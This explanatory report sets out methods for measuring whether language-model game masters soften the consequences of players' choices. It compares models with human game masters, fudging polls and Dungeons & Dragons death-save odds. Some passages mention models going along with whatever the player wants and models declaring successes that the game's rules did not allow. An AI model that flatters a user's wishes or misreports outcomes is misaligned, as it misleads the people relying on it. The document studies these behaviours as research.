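# Human game masters and published fiction as reference points for judging whether AI role-play softens consequences

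## What it takes to say that an outcome was softened

People play tabletop role-playing games mostly by talking. Each player controls one fictional person, the player character, and says what that person does. Another participant, the game master, describes the world, speaks for everybody else in it and decides what follows from the players' actions. The game master is called the Dungeon Master in *Dungeons & Dragons*, which first came out in 1974 and is still the most popular game of this kind, and the Keeper in the horror game *Call of Cthulhu*.

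Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now act as game masters too, and some players complain that they are too lenient. For example, a hero who insults the king gets only a stern look. These players may well be right, but checking requires a standard for comparison, and the natural one is what human game masters and storytellers do. An outcome is softened if it is milder than the one the chosen standard gives for the same choice in the same situation. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the choice and the situation are the same.

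### How a session runs

D&D Beyond's *Playing the Game*, the publisher's online rules for Dungeons & Dragons, divides play into three repeating steps. The game master describes a scene, the players say what their characters do, and the game master narrates the results, which usually leads to another decision.

Before the game master can narrate a result, somebody has to settle what it is. Simple actions, such as crossing an empty room and opening an unlocked door, succeed without a roll. If the game master thinks an attempt could either succeed or fail, the player rolls a twenty-sided die, adds bonuses for the character's talent and training, and compares the total with a target number. The game master sets this number, typically between 5 for a very easy task and 30 for a nearly impossible one. The test for when to roll is similar in Call of Cthulhu. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators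 in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls for a roll when an action is uncertain, it isn't routine, and failure would have serious consequences. Otherwise, the action succeeds. A few games have no dice, and the game master compares scores or simply judges.

Even with dice, the game master uses a lot of judgement in deciding whether anyone rolls, how high the target is, and what happens on a failure. Bell of Lost Souls' *D&D Has Rules For That Too?!* quotes an example from the Dungeon Master's Guide, the handbook for game masters, in which a character petitions a queen. She might refuse to help if the persuasion roll fails, or throw the character in the dungeon if it fails by 5 or more.

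Suppose the target is 15 and the character adds 3 to the die. A roll of 12 or more succeeds (45% of the time), a roll from 8 to 11 leads to a refusal (20%), and a roll of 7 or less leads to the dungeon (35%). So the same choice in the same situation has three correct outcomes, and the petitioner avoids the dungeon in nearly two thirds of cases. The handbook also makes the dungeon optional, so a game master can follow the rules without ever jailing anyone for a bad speech.

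### What a language model does in that seat

What it takes to say that an outcome was softened depends on how much of the game is handled by software outside the model. One of the first notable cases was AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on a version of the early model GPT-2 (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models and Games*). The player typed an action and the model continued the story. The game had no dice, and according to *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025), it also didn't track the state of the world or the characters' health. In a design like that, how badly things go depends entirely on what the model writes next.

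Later systems give the model more structure. In *RPGBENCH*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models run text games in rounds. In each round, the model planned which events would start or end, narrated them, offered the player three possible actions and updated a set of numbers, such as a character's skill or another character's trust. Every event had conditions for success, and an automatic check caught cases where a model declared a success although the numbers did not meet them. The check measures a model against the game's own rules and involves no human storyteller.

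*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) runs a simplified Dungeons & Dragons adventure in three rooms. One model checks each action against the rules and the story, and another narrates. In combat, a twenty-sided die rather than a model determines whether an action works. The game ends when the final boss or the player characters die. But the model still chooses what enemies do on their turns, so it can soften a fight in ways the die rolls would not reveal, such as having an enemy heal an ally when it could finish off a wounded hero.

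Six of the nine experienced players who tried that system said their choices had little or no impact on the game. This problem is easy to confuse with softening, but it differs because a model that loses track of what the player did may produce harsh results as well as mild ones. The researchers connect the problem to their prompts, which included only the last three phases of play and a plot summary. Their models were also small or old by late-2026 standards (GPT-4o-mini was one), so the survey is better evidence of how such a system can go wrong than of how current models behave.

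Jørgensen and colleagues take a related worry from the survey by Gallotta and colleagues. It is over-compliance, in which the model goes along with whatever the player wants and the game veers away from the intended story. This worry is about plot, but a player who gets every wish would probably also avoid most harm.

### Why a mild result proves little

The dice alone can produce a mild result, as the queen's petitioner found, and so can a group's style of play. D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, the publisher's advice to game masters, asks them to choose between gritty realism and a more cinematic style. It suggests that groups agree beforehand on which harms, including character death, they don't want in the game. When villains threaten the people and places that characters love, it recommends giving the characters a chance to prevent the worst. A game master who rolls in secret may ignore a critical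 hit to save a character's life.

The same advice still allows for tragedy, as long as it follows from the characters' own actions and decisions, and accepts that characters die from time to time. But mercy is also part of how human game masters run games. If a model lets a player escape from a burning building, a competent human might have done the same, so one transcript isn't enough to show that the model softened the outcome.

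### A scale for severity

Comparing outcomes across games, films and novels requires a common scale for how bad an outcome was. This report uses its own scale, given below, rather than one from a rulebook or published study. The examples all follow from one invented choice, in which a thief named Mara jumps between two rooftops with the city watch chasing her.

| Level | Meaning | What happens to Mara |
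|---|---|---|
| 0 | No cost | She lands safely and gets away |
| 1 | Setback | She lands, but drops the jewels she stole |
| 2 | Harm that is soon repaired | She breaks a wrist, and a healer mends it the next day |
| 3 | Lasting harm | She shatters a leg and never runs again |
| 4 | Death or an equally final loss | She falls and dies |

Levels 3 and 4 are severe outcomes. The numbers only rank outcomes, and the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 0 to 1. An average severity of 1.7 therefore wouldn't mean much, and it is safer to count how often outcomes reach a given level.

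Some cases are hard to score. Dungeons & Dragons has magic that revives the dead. If Mara's friends bring her back within the hour, with no lasting harm, her death belongs at level 2, because the scale measures what lasts. Time also matters for the queen's petitioner, since a night in the dungeon is level 2 and ten years is level 3. If the transcript stops too early, a scorer can't tell which level applies. Yu and colleagues ended their main simulations after the tenth round, which was a sensible way to save effort when testing rule-following but makes it harder to find out whether an injury healed.

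### A rate needs a denominator

"Characters die 15% of the time" has no definite meaning without a denominator, the set of cases the rate is calculated over.

Take an invented campaign (a campaign is a string of adventures with the same group) of 20 sessions, 5 player characters and 3 deaths. Over the campaign the players make 60 risky choices, meaning decisions that, as the game master described the situation, could plausibly lead to a severe outcome. The same three deaths then give:

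- 3 in 20, or 15% per session
- 3 in 60, or 5% per risky choice
- 3 over 5, or 0.6 deaths per character

All three figures are right, but a reader who saw them in three different articles would think they described different games. The figures also depend on assumptions. The first is the share of sessions with a death only if each death happened in a separate session; if all three characters died in one fight, that share is 5%. The third drops to 0.375 if the players who lost characters bring in new ones, because eight characters have then taken part.

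One could also calculate the death rate over every step of play. *Understanding 5e's Core Interaction* (Mike, 2024), an article on the game-mastering site Sly Flourish, describes a session as dozens of those describe, act and narrate steps. At thirty steps a session, the invented campaign has 600 steps and a death rate of 0.5% per step.

Rates per session are especially misleading for comparing people with models. If one group makes three risky choices a session and another makes six, the second will have twice as many deaths per session even if both game masters are equally harsh. It's also unclear what counts as a session with a chatbot, since a game may last ten exchanges or several weeks. Deaths per risky choice is a better measure, provided that whoever labels the choices doesn't see what happened next. Otherwise, choices that ended badly will look riskier in hindsight than those that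 ended well, and the rate will come out too high.

### The softening gap

With a scale and a denominator in hand, softening becomes something one can calculate. Write *s* for the situation, *a* for the player's action and *k* for a level on the severity scale. The softening gap at level *k* is

**gap(*k*) = P(human outcome ≥ *k* | *s*, *a*) − P(model outcome ≥ *k* | *s*, *a*)**

The gap is the probability that a human game master imposes an outcome at least that severe, minus the probability that the model does, given the same situation and the same action. It is positive if the model softened the outcome and negative if the model was harsher than the humans. The situations have to match in everything that would change a fair ruling: the rules in use, the genre, the character's abilities and whatever the group agreed about death.

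Suppose forty game masters each rule on Mara's jump and twelve of them kill or cripple her, while a model does so in four runs out of forty. The gap at level 3 is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points. With forty rulings on each side, the usual 95% margin is about 17 points either way, so the true gap could be as small as 3 points.

The gap also depends on the level at which it is measured. A model might make Mara fail exactly as often as the humans do but have her break her wrist in every fall. Its gap would be zero at level 1 and large at level 3, so someone who counted only failures would judge the model fair.

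### Why raw totals mislead

Comparing how often severe outcomes occur in human and model transcripts can mislead, even with the right denominator, because the players may have made different choices. Suppose human game masters and a model follow the same policy, imposing a severe outcome after 30% of high-stakes choices and 5% of low-stakes ones. If the model's players made a smaller share of high-stakes choices, its transcripts would be expected to show a lower rate of severe outcomes even though the policies are identical.

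| | Human transcripts | Model transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outcomes after high-stakes choices | 30% | 30% |
| Severe outcomes after low-stakes choices | 5% | 5% |
| Share of choices that are high-stakes | 50% | 10% |
| Severe outcomes overall | 17.5% | 7.5% |

The human total is 17.5% (half of 30% plus half of 5%), and the model's is 7.5% (a tenth of 30% plus nine tenths of 5%). The humans look more than twice as harsh, although neither side softened anything and their rates are the same for each kind of choice. Statisticians call this a difference in case mix and usually correct for it by applying the model's rates to the human mix of choices. Here that gives 17.5%, the same as the human total.

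Case mix can also hide real softening. If the model imposes severe outcomes after only 20% of high-stakes choices, but five in six of its players' choices are high-stakes, its overall rate of severe outcomes is 17.5%. This is the same as the humans' overall rate, so comparing the totals doesn't reveal the 10-point gap on high-stakes choices.

The game master can affect the mix of high-stakes and low-stakes choices. In the games that Yu and colleagues ran, the model wrote the three actions offered each round, so a model that never offered anything dangerous would have produced a gentle game without making a single lenient ruling. By design, the softening gap does not measure this. Anyone who suspects it should report the share of high-stakes choices separately and ask who created them. Sorting choices into only two bins is also crude, since the human "high-stakes" bin may contain deadlier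 situations than the model's.

Human evidence comes from played sessions, published fiction and matched scenarios. Played sessions have real players and real rulings, but the mix of choices depends on what the group happened to do. In published fiction, which includes gamebooks, films and novels, an author fixed the outcomes in advance. Such fiction is the natural comparison for the happy endings people notice in machine-written stories. A matched scenario gives human game masters and models the same situation and player action, as the formula for the gap requires.

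## Recorded and logged tabletop sessions

Played sessions are the most direct evidence of how harsh human game masters are. Researchers have released three large collections, all from Dungeons & Dragons. *Storytelling with Dialogue* (Rameshkumar and Bailey, 2020) provides transcripts of *Critical Role*, a web series in which voice actors play the game live. *FIREBALL* (Zhu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides logs of fights played on Discord, a messaging program. *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) collects "play-by-post" games, in which people take turns by posting on a web forum.

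All three teams wanted material for training language models to summarise or continue a game. None of them scored outcomes for severity, so anyone who wants a reference rate has to extract it from the session records.

| | Critical Role dataset | FIREBALL | Play-by-post corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 159 episodes, 398,682 turns | 24,748 fights, about 8 million messages | 896 campaigns, 815,106 turns |
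| Source | Fan transcripts of one show | Discord groups that opted in | D&D Beyond's forum |
| Evidence of injury | What people say aloud | Hit points before and after each command | What people write |
| Main gaps | Hit points, most of the tone of voice | The wider story, inventories, positions on the map | Hit points |
| Knock-outs | Need annotation | Mostly readable from the log | Need annotation |
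| Deaths | Need annotation | Need checking against the chat | Need annotation |

### The Critical Role transcripts

The dataset covers 113 episodes of the show's first campaign and 46 of its second. Fans transcribed the speech and wrote the episode summaries, which run to about 2,000 words each. The dataset has no labels for injury or death, and Hugging Face, which hosts a copy, lists only "N/A" for the annotation process.

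Rameshkumar and Bailey split the summaries into short pieces and matched each piece to the stretch of dialogue it describes, producing 34,243 pairs. A researcher could search the summaries for deaths and injuries, then read the matching dialogue to see what the player chose and how the game master ruled.

This would probably catch most deaths, but it would badly undercount risky choices, because fans are more likely to write down a death than a reckless plan that had no consequences. A rate of deaths per risky choice needs both counts. Finding the missing choices means reading the episodes themselves, which last several hours and average about 2,500 turns. Reading a random sample would make this manageable.

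A bigger problem is that the same person, Matthew Mercer, was the game master in both campaigns and takes 28% of all the turns in the dataset. The result describes his habits no matter how many of his rulings are scored, and a model that is gentler than Mercer may still be harsher than most game masters.

### Deaths and knock-outs on the show

Hit points measure a character's health. In the current rules, a player character who drops to zero usually falls unconscious, which players call a knock-out, and then recovers or dies depending on later die rolls and whether anyone helps. A knock-out with a quick recovery and a death that magic reverses are both level 2 on the severity scale, while a permanent death is level 4, so the three need separate counts.

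Critical Role's first campaign, which followed a party named Vox Machina, ran for 115 episodes, according to Horton and Beard's *The Critical Role of New Media in Transforming Gamers into Remixers*. The fan-written *Vox Machina* page on the Critical Role Miraheze wiki lists nine members, two of them deceased. That is 1.7 deaths per 100 episodes, or 22% of the members.

These are rough figures for permanent death, since a member who died and came back would count as alive. The total including reversed deaths could be much higher. The list also doesn't separate deaths in play from deaths written into the story for other reasons, such as a player leaving. Without a count of knock-outs, we can't work out how often a knock-out led to death.

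The fan site CritRoleStats kept a table of knock-outs in the second campaign, listing the episode, time and cause of each. A programmer, callmedeeray, copied 105 rows of it into *critrolestats-kos*. The copy has no date, so it is unclear how many episodes those rows cover, and dividing 105 by the length of the campaign would be a mistake.

The start of the table is more useful because the rows are in order. It lists eight knock-outs of player characters in the first eight episodes: two each for Molly, Caleb and Nott, and one each for Fjord and Jester. That averages one per episode, or about 1.1 per character across the original cast of seven.

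None of the eight knock-outs led to death, but with so few cases, a true death rate as high as 31% per knock-out would still produce eight survivals about one time in twenty. The cases also aren't independent, since several happened minutes apart in the same fight.

Two of the first ten rows have the note "Died". Both notes refer to Frumpkin, a familiar (a spirit in animal form that a wizard can summon again). A program that searched the table for "Died" would count two deaths in nine episodes, although every hero was still alive.

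The campaign did kill heroes later on. *prepare your emotions for critical role* (2022), an article for new viewers, mentions player-character deaths without counting them. According to the Critical Role Wiki, one of those characters, Molly, died when the party ambushed a band of slavers. His own magic left him unconscious, and the slavers' leader killed him. Mercer, the game master, controlled that leader, so Molly's death depended on Mercer's decision as well as on dice.

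Taliesin Jaffe played both Molly and Caduceus in the same campaign, so a rate per character for the whole campaign would have to count eight characters rather than seven.

Calculating a rate for the whole campaign would require the complete table of knock-outs and a list of deaths that notes which ones magic reversed. Fans may well have compiled both, but the figures above are too sparse to serve as a reference rate.

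### Hit points in FIREBALL

FIREBALL is the only one of the three collections in which a computer tracked injuries. Its players used Avrae, a Discord bot that rolls the dice and updates everyone's hit points during a fight. With permission from the game's publisher, Zhu and colleagues logged 2.1 million commands and 1.3 million snapshots of the state of a fight, along with the players' messages.

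FIREBALL uses "session" to mean a single fight, which averages about 85 commands and 320 messages. An evening of play may include three fights or none, so a knock-out rate per FIREBALL session is not comparable with a rate per Critical Role episode.

Knock-outs should be fairly easy to count. The documentation by Zhu and colleagues shows each character's health as a number and a word, such as 12 of 34 hit points and "Bloodied". The files also give a class and level, such as "Fighter 3", for characters who have them, which helps to tell heroes from monsters. A researcher could follow each hero's hit points through a fight, counting a knock-out when they reach zero and a rescue when they rise again.

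This would take a modest amount of programming. The Erdős Institute data science project *D&D Combat Length Predictor* already reduced each of the 24,748 files to a single row to predict how many rounds a fight would last. Replacing the number of rounds with the number of heroes who fell would give a first estimate of how often fights go badly.

Deaths are harder, for three reasons:

- **The label may be wrong for heroes.** One published example shows a monster at −19 hit points out of 39 with the word "Dead". If Avrae puts the same word on every character at zero or below, it marks unconscious heroes as dead, so somebody would have to compare a sample with the chat.
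- **The log stops when the fight does.** A hero who is dead at that point may be alive again an hour later. The files include character names and anonymous IDs for the people controlling them, so one could look for the same hero in a later fight. Finding the hero would suggest survival or revival, but a failed search would prove little, because the group may simply have stopped playing.
- **Some fights have no recorded end.** The log has 24,748 starts and 23,469 ends, a difference of about 5%. Avrae closes a fight after a month without activity and logs no end for it. Some groups may have walked away because the fight was going terribly, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone in those fights survived.

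Using the players' descriptions instead of the hit points would introduce a different error. Zhu and colleagues noticed that people tend to describe only the high points of a fight, such as a kill, so a death rate based on descriptions alone would probably be too high. The models they trained on these descriptions tended to describe any damage as fatal. In one case, a model announced the death of a monster that an arrow had only wounded. Training on human play can therefore make a model too harsh, at least towards monsters.

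Short excerpts are also a poor basis for scoring. When experienced players rated lines from these fights, they judged that the human players' lines made sense only 54% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suspect that many of those lines referred to earlier events that the raters couldn't see. People scoring severity would face the same difficulty, since a broken sword may be a trivial loss or the end of a ten-year quest, depending on what happened earlier.

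Hit points also don't record most level 3 outcomes, since a hero can leave a fight at full health after losing a hand, a title or a brother. FIREBALL could therefore support a good estimate of knock-outs in combat, and perhaps of deaths, but not of severe outcomes in general.

### Play-by-post forums

The corpus from Callison-Burch and colleagues contains 58 million words and 532,270 dice rolls. Its 896 campaigns should include hundreds of different game masters, which is a major advantage over Critical Role. Researchers can use it to study how much game masters differ, which matters when comparing a model with a typical game master.

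Campaigns here are much shorter than those on Critical Role. They average 910 turns, just over a third as many as a single episode of the show, though forum posts are longer and the average campaign has about twice as many words as an episode. A low number of deaths per campaign might only mean that most campaigns were short.

The forum has no record of hit points. Callison-Burch and colleagues used simple rules to guess other facts from the text. For example, they assumed that a character's name is the one its player mentions most often, and that a fight starts when people roll for turn order and ends after several turns without a roll. The rules yielded information for around 60% of turns, and a trained classifier filled in the rest. They did not extract injuries or deaths.

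They also trained a language model to track these facts from turn to turn, but it got every fact right only 58% of the time. Current models would probably do far better, and could do a first search of the corpus for deaths. People would still have to check a sample by hand, especially if the same family of models will later be tested for softening, because a model that plays down harm when it tells a story might also do so when it reads one.

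The forum's dice rolls can help locate the players' decisions. *I Cast Detect Thoughts* (2022) used a similar forum corpus, which contained chit-chat, arguments about rules and out-of-order replies. To handle this, it looked for ability checks, the rolls that decide whether something like sneaking past a guard succeeds, and treated the posts containing them as player actions.

That filter would produce only a rough shortlist of risky choices. It would include rolls that rarely put anyone in danger, such as a roll to notice a strange smell, and it would miss risky choices that can be made without a roll, such as walking into a dragon's cave. Human labellers would still need to judge each decision from the posts leading up to it.

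### Tournaments

Every group in these collections faces different situations. Convention tournaments avoid much of this problem because many game masters run the same adventure for different groups, often with the same ready-made characters. Two well-known examples are the long-running Dungeons & Dragons Open and *Tomb of Horrors*, a notoriously deadly adventure that the game's co-creator Gary Gygax ran at the Origins convention in 1975.

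Score sheets from such an event could show how many characters survived at each table. Suppose each table has six characters, and each character has a 50% chance of dying, independently of the others. Tables would lose three characters on average, and 78% of them would lose between two and four. A much wider spread would suggest that the game masters or the players differed, or that characters tended to die together.

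It is unclear whether complete score sheets survive from either event. Stories about whole parties dying in the Tomb are anecdotes, and people retell the disasters more often than the uneventful runs. Even a full set of results would describe an unusual kind of play. Tournament designers need to separate strong teams from weak ones, and players who will never use a character again have less reason to be careful with it. Tournament death rates would therefore be a poor target for a model running an ordinary campaign.

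### Existing comparisons with models

No published study appears to have measured the severity of outcomes across these three collections. Sweetser (2024), in *Large Language Models and Video Games*, reviewed 76 papers and found three on role-playing games. One was about designing games, another was FIREBALL, and the third tested chatbots as game masters. She mentions no measure of severity in her summaries of the three. Her review is weak evidence that no such study exists, since her search was for video games and ended in January 2024.

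Maisto (2025), in *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM*, comes closer to the comparison needed to judge softening. He compared eight Critical Role transcripts with eight sessions in which copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, played the game master and all three heroes. But he wanted to know whether the model's language resembled speech or writing, so he analyzed vocabulary and grammar rather than what happened to the characters.

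His texts would not work well for comparing death counts. The human transcripts average about 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the generated ones about 11,000, so characters have far more time to die in the human sessions. The model also made the players' choices, so a low death rate could reflect cautious heroes rather than a lenient game master.

### Who gets recorded

Critical Role's players are professional performers with an audience. Horton and Beard describe a February 2020 episode that the cast played in front of more than 3,800 people. Performing for an audience could raise or lower the rate of character deaths. A death makes for a memorable episode, but the characters are also valuable to the company that produces the show, and Vox Machina went on to star in an animated series.

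According to the Critical Role Wiki, the group played its first game in December 2012, but the show didn't begin until March 2015. The show might never have existed if all the characters had died before then.

Survivorship bias affects any collection that favours long-lasting groups. For example, 50 harsh groups and 50 gentle ones might start playing, and half of the harsh groups and a tenth of the gentle ones might break up after a disaster in the first year. A researcher who started recording in the second year would find 25 harsh groups and 45 gentle ones, so the harsh share would have fallen from 50% to 36% although no game master had changed style. A model would look harsher when judged against the remaining groups than against all the groups that started.

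FIREBALL has a different bias, because its recordings start only when a fight does. It would leave out the petitioner who might end up in the queen's dungeon and the hero who insults a king, unless a fight broke out. Complaints about lenient models are often about such scenes. The players also saw a notice that Avrae was recording and could opt out of any individual fight, so the most embarrassing defeats may be missing.

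Transcripts of speech lose information too. "Are you sure you want to do that?" can be a joke, a routine question or a clear warning that the character is about to die, and often only the game master's voice shows which. The Critical Role transcripts note laughter in places, but a labeller working from text will still misjudge how dangerous some choices seemed at the table. This is much less of a problem with play-by-post games, because the players also relied mainly on the text. Those games are also the closest of the three to how people play with a chatbot, so they are the best place to start labelling risky choices.

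## How human game masters decide whether to spare a character

Death counts from recorded play reflect the game master's choice to be strict or lenient. If human game masters often save characters, the rate of character deaths in their games already includes a good deal of softening, and a model that matches that rate is about as lenient as they are. Splitting a death into steps helps show where the softening occurs.

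### The steps to a character's death

Five things usually have to happen before a player character is dead for good. The game master has some control over each of them, as Mara's jump between the rooftops shows.

| Step | What the game master can do | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Danger appears | Choose how deadly it is and how clearly to signal it | The street is two storeys down, not five |
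| The player takes the risk | Give a warning, or let the player take the action back | "It's a long way. Are you sure?" |
| The roll fails | Skip the roll, or set a low target | She needs a 10, not a 15 |
| The failure is severe | Choose among the harms that would make sense | She hits a balcony and breaks a wrist |
| Nobody saves or revives her | Send help, or make magic available | A priest happens to be passing |

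The second step is easy to overlook. The 2024 Dungeon Master's Guide, available on the online gaming site Roll20, describes some game masters who hold players to everything they say and others who let them change their minds freely. A common compromise lets players retract an action until they learn its consequences. If Mara's player hears the warning and decides to take the stairs instead, a labeller who records only final actions will miss the risky choice.

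Many game masters also adjust the first step by fitting the danger to the characters. Some evidence comes from a poll in *Dungeons & Dragons Twitter, YouTube, and Facebook Poll Results* (Mike, 2017), a running archive of one-question social media polls. Of 276 game masters, 26% said they chose monsters to suit the story and didn't really balance fights. Nearly all the others used some gauge of difficulty.

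Small mercies at each step can prevent many deaths because the probabilities multiply. Suppose that under a strict game master, players go through with 80% of their dangerous ideas, half of those attempts fail, half of the failures are potentially fatal, and half of the characters in mortal danger get no help. Then 10% of the ideas end in death. A gentler game master who lowers each of the four figures by a fifth reduces the death rate to about 4%, although no single ruling would look especially generous.

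Deaths per session depend on all five steps, but the softening gap covers only the last three because it takes the situation and the player's action as given.

### What the dice alone would do

For the last step, the rules of Dungeons & Dragons supply a rate that doesn't depend on anyone's mercy. When damage takes a character to zero hit points, the character dies at once if the leftover damage is at least as large as their maximum hit points. D&D Wiki's *Dropping to 0 Hit Points* gives the example of a cleric with a maximum of 12 and 6 remaining, who dies on taking 18 damage. Otherwise the character falls unconscious and rolls a twenty-sided die at the start of each turn. Players call this roll a death saving throw:

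- A 20 (5% of rolls) restores the character to consciousness.
- A roll from 10 to 19 (50%) is a success.
- A roll from 2 to 9 (40%) is a failure.
- A 1 (5%) counts as two failures.

Three failures kill the character, while three successes make the character stable, meaning unconscious but no longer dying. As Arcane Eye's *Understanding Death Saves in D&D 5e (Updated for 2024 Rules)* points out, the roll normally has no modifiers, so the character's talents don't affect it.

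Write *D*(*s*, *f*) for the probability that a character with *s* successes and *f* failures eventually dies if everyone leaves them alone. Each roll moves the character to a new pair of totals, so

***D*(*s*, *f*) = 0.5 × *D*(*s* + 1, *f*) + 0.4 × *D*(*s*, *f* + 1) + 0.05 × *D*(*s*, *f* + 2)**

The 5% chance of a 20 adds nothing, since the character survives. *D* is 0 at three successes and 1 at three or more failures, and we can work backwards from there. With two successes and two failures, the next roll settles the matter, and 9 or less is fatal, so *D*(2, 2) is 45%. With one success and two failures, the character dies at once 45% of the time and moves to *D*(2, 2) half of the time, which gives 45% + 0.5 × 45% = 67.5%. The other values follow in the same way:

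| Chance of dying | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes | 40.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| 1 success | 26.5% | 43.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 successes | 11.5% | 23.0% | 45.0% |

A character who has just fallen starts in the top left corner, with a 40.5% chance of dying, a 41.4% chance of becoming stable, and an 18.1% chance of waking by rolling a 20.

Players sometimes get the chance of dying wrong. In the EN World forum thread *My biggest gripe with 5e design*, they disagreed about whether it was about 40% or about 10%, and one of them calculated 11.7%. The lower figure is close to 11.5%, the chance of collecting three failures before any success, but it leaves out characters who get at least one success before dying, and most characters who die this way do.

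### Why fewer characters die in practice

The 40.5% figure applies only if nobody intervenes, and in a real fight someone usually does. Any healing wakes the character, according to EN World's *How Do Death and Resurrection Work in D&D 5E?*, and a companion can stabilise them with a fairly easy medical roll, or without a roll if the companion has a healer's kit.

Companions normally have time to help a dying character. The character rolls once per round, and everybody else in the fight acts between rolls. Nobody can die on the first roll, because even a 1 counts as only two failures. The chance of dying on the second is 4.25%. By the third roll, every companion still standing has had at least two turns, so a group that always helps by then cuts the death rate from 40.5% to 4.25%. Such help may explain much of the early record of Critical Role's second campaign, where all eight knocked-out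 heroes survived. If everyone had left them alone, all eight would have survived only about 1.6% of the time.

The players make those rescues, but the game master decides what the enemies do in the meantime. According to EN World, any damage to a character at zero hit points counts as a failed death save, and a critical hit counts as two. An attack that hits an unconscious character from within five feet is automatically critical. One arrow from across the room therefore raises the chance of death from 40.5% to 58.3%. One blow from an adjacent ogre raises it to 78.8%, and a second kills the character.

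A game master can spare a fallen hero by having the ogre attack someone else. It's hard to tell from a transcript whether this was mercy, since an ogre might well sensibly attack the people who are still hitting it. If a model's ogres never finish anyone off, that counts as softening only if ogres run by human game masters sometimes do.

### Fudging

A game master fudges by secretly changing a die roll or a hidden number to alter an outcome. EN World's *Everybody Cheats?* describes game masters who ignore rolls for or against the player characters when the result doesn't suit the game they are trying to create.

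For at least three editions, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons has allowed game masters to spare a character. A participant in the forum thread *A DMG for all of us* quotes two of the older handbooks. The one for edition 3.5, from 2003, treats the game master as an umpire who can't really cheat, and offers the rule of thumb that a character shouldn't die trivially through a fluke of the dice unless the player was doing something really stupid. But it also describes a default method in which the game master and the players accept bad luck along with good. The 2014 handbook gives the example of two critical hits in a row that would kill a character, and lets the game master turn the second into a normal hit or a miss. It advises doing this rarely and secretly, because players who notice may stop believing that the risk is real.

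The 2024 text on Roll20 keeps both conditions. It also allows for open rolling, which lets players see that the game master is impartial.

*Shared Fantasy* (Fine, 1983) is an early description of how people behave at the table. Fine, a sociologist, immersed himself in several role-playing games and studied how the players dealt with each other. Fogarty notes in a review, also titled *Shared Fantasy*, that Dungeons & Dragons had been on sale for less than ten years when the book came out. Fieldwork like this helps explain why a referee might protect someone's character, because the researcher knows the people and sees the pressure they are under. But the groups that one sociologist happened to join are a poor sample for estimating how often referees do this, especially forty years later.

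The available numbers come mainly from online polls. Besides Mike's, a forum user ran a poll and asked people to answer it as players (Skyscraper, in *Do you want your DM to fudge?*).

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike, August 2017 | 914 game masters | Do you roll in the open or hide your rolls? | 70% hide them |
| Mike, September 2017 | 523 game masters | Do you regularly alter monsters' hit points during combat? | About 75% do |
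| Mike, October 2021 | 1,321 game masters | Are you willing to change a monster's hit points once combat has begun? | 92% are |
| Mike, November 2021 | 490 players | Do you notice your game master fudging monsters' hit points? | 33% do |
| Skyscraper | 198 forum users | Do you want your game master to fudge? | 24% yes, 39% almost never, 37% never |

Skyscraper also mentions a companion poll in which four out of five game masters admitted to fudging rolls at least sometimes. Another thread, *How do players feel about DM fudging?*, collects older polls from 2010 and 2011 in which almost two thirds of game masters admitted to it.

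All of these respondents chose to answer, and Mike says his polls suffer from selection bias. People with strong opinions about fudging are probably more likely to vote. A participant in the thread *Fudging* also warns that the two forum polls may have reached quite different groups of people, so the difference between their results may not mean that game masters fudge far more than players want. And if we count "almost never" as permission for rare cases, 63% of Skyscraper's respondents accept some fudging.

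The polls are decent evidence that fudging is common among game masters who discuss the hobby online. They are much less useful for estimating how many characters it saves, because a game master who changed one roll in five years and another who changes several every evening can both say they fudge. Some fudging also makes games harsher, since giving a monster more hit points prolongs the fight and puts the heroes in more danger. In the September 2017 poll, 70% altered hit points both up and down, and just 1% only reduced them.

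Hidden rolls aren't good evidence of fudging either. The role-playing blog The Alexandrian assumes in one post that game masters should never fudge, then discusses why they might still hide their rolls. One reason is that it's more convenient to roll behind the screen that shields their notes.

A large set of transcripts could provide statistical evidence that game masters secretly spare some characters. In Dungeons & Dragons, an attack made with a single die is normally a critical hit 5% of the time, so 2,000 such attacks on badly wounded heroes should produce about 100. If the game masters announced only 60, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The shortfall would show that somebody was suppressing critical hits, or at least not announcing them, but not which heroes should have died.

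### What game masters think they are for

Game masters also disagree about whether they should spare characters at all. D&D Beyond asks them to be impartial and to make rulings that ensure everyone has fun. These aims conflict when a fair roll kills a player's favourite character, and several schools of play have developed around different ways of resolving that conflict.

**Old-school play.** Finch (2008) is a short primer on playing in the style of the earliest Dungeons & Dragons. Its ideal game master is a referee who favours neither the party nor the monsters. Players are not entitled to meet only monsters they can beat, and they should know when to run. Much of the danger therefore comes at the first step, before any roll, and avoiding it depends on the players' wits.

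Even so, Finch's referee has wide discretion. In one of his examples, a player looks for the edges of a covered pit. The referee decides that the floor is too dark and cracked for the edges to show, but Finch comments that another referee might let the player see the trap. Traditionally, a pit opens one time in six when someone steps on it. In another example, a player leaps from a ledge to stab a goblin and rolls a 2. The referee invents a second roll, and the character stabs himself in the leg for two points of damage. No rule required this injury, and the referee could also have ruled that the character broke his neck.

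The later old-school text *Principia Apocrypha* likewise tells referees to be impartial and to make a common-sense ruling when the rules don't cover a situation. That excludes favouritism, but characters can still die at very different rates under two impartial referees.

In **Apocalypse World**, a game set after the end of civilisation, the game master doesn't roll dice, so there are no rolls to fudge. The game master chooses "moves", such as announcing that something bad is about to happen. *Guidelines for choosing your moves* (2017), a post on The Daily Apocalypse, Jason D'Angelo's blog about the rulebook, quotes the main advice that the game master should normally make a move that sets up trouble and leaves the players time to react. If the players fail a roll, or ignore trouble that is already on its way, the next move can be as hard and direct as the game master likes, and preferably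 irrevocable.

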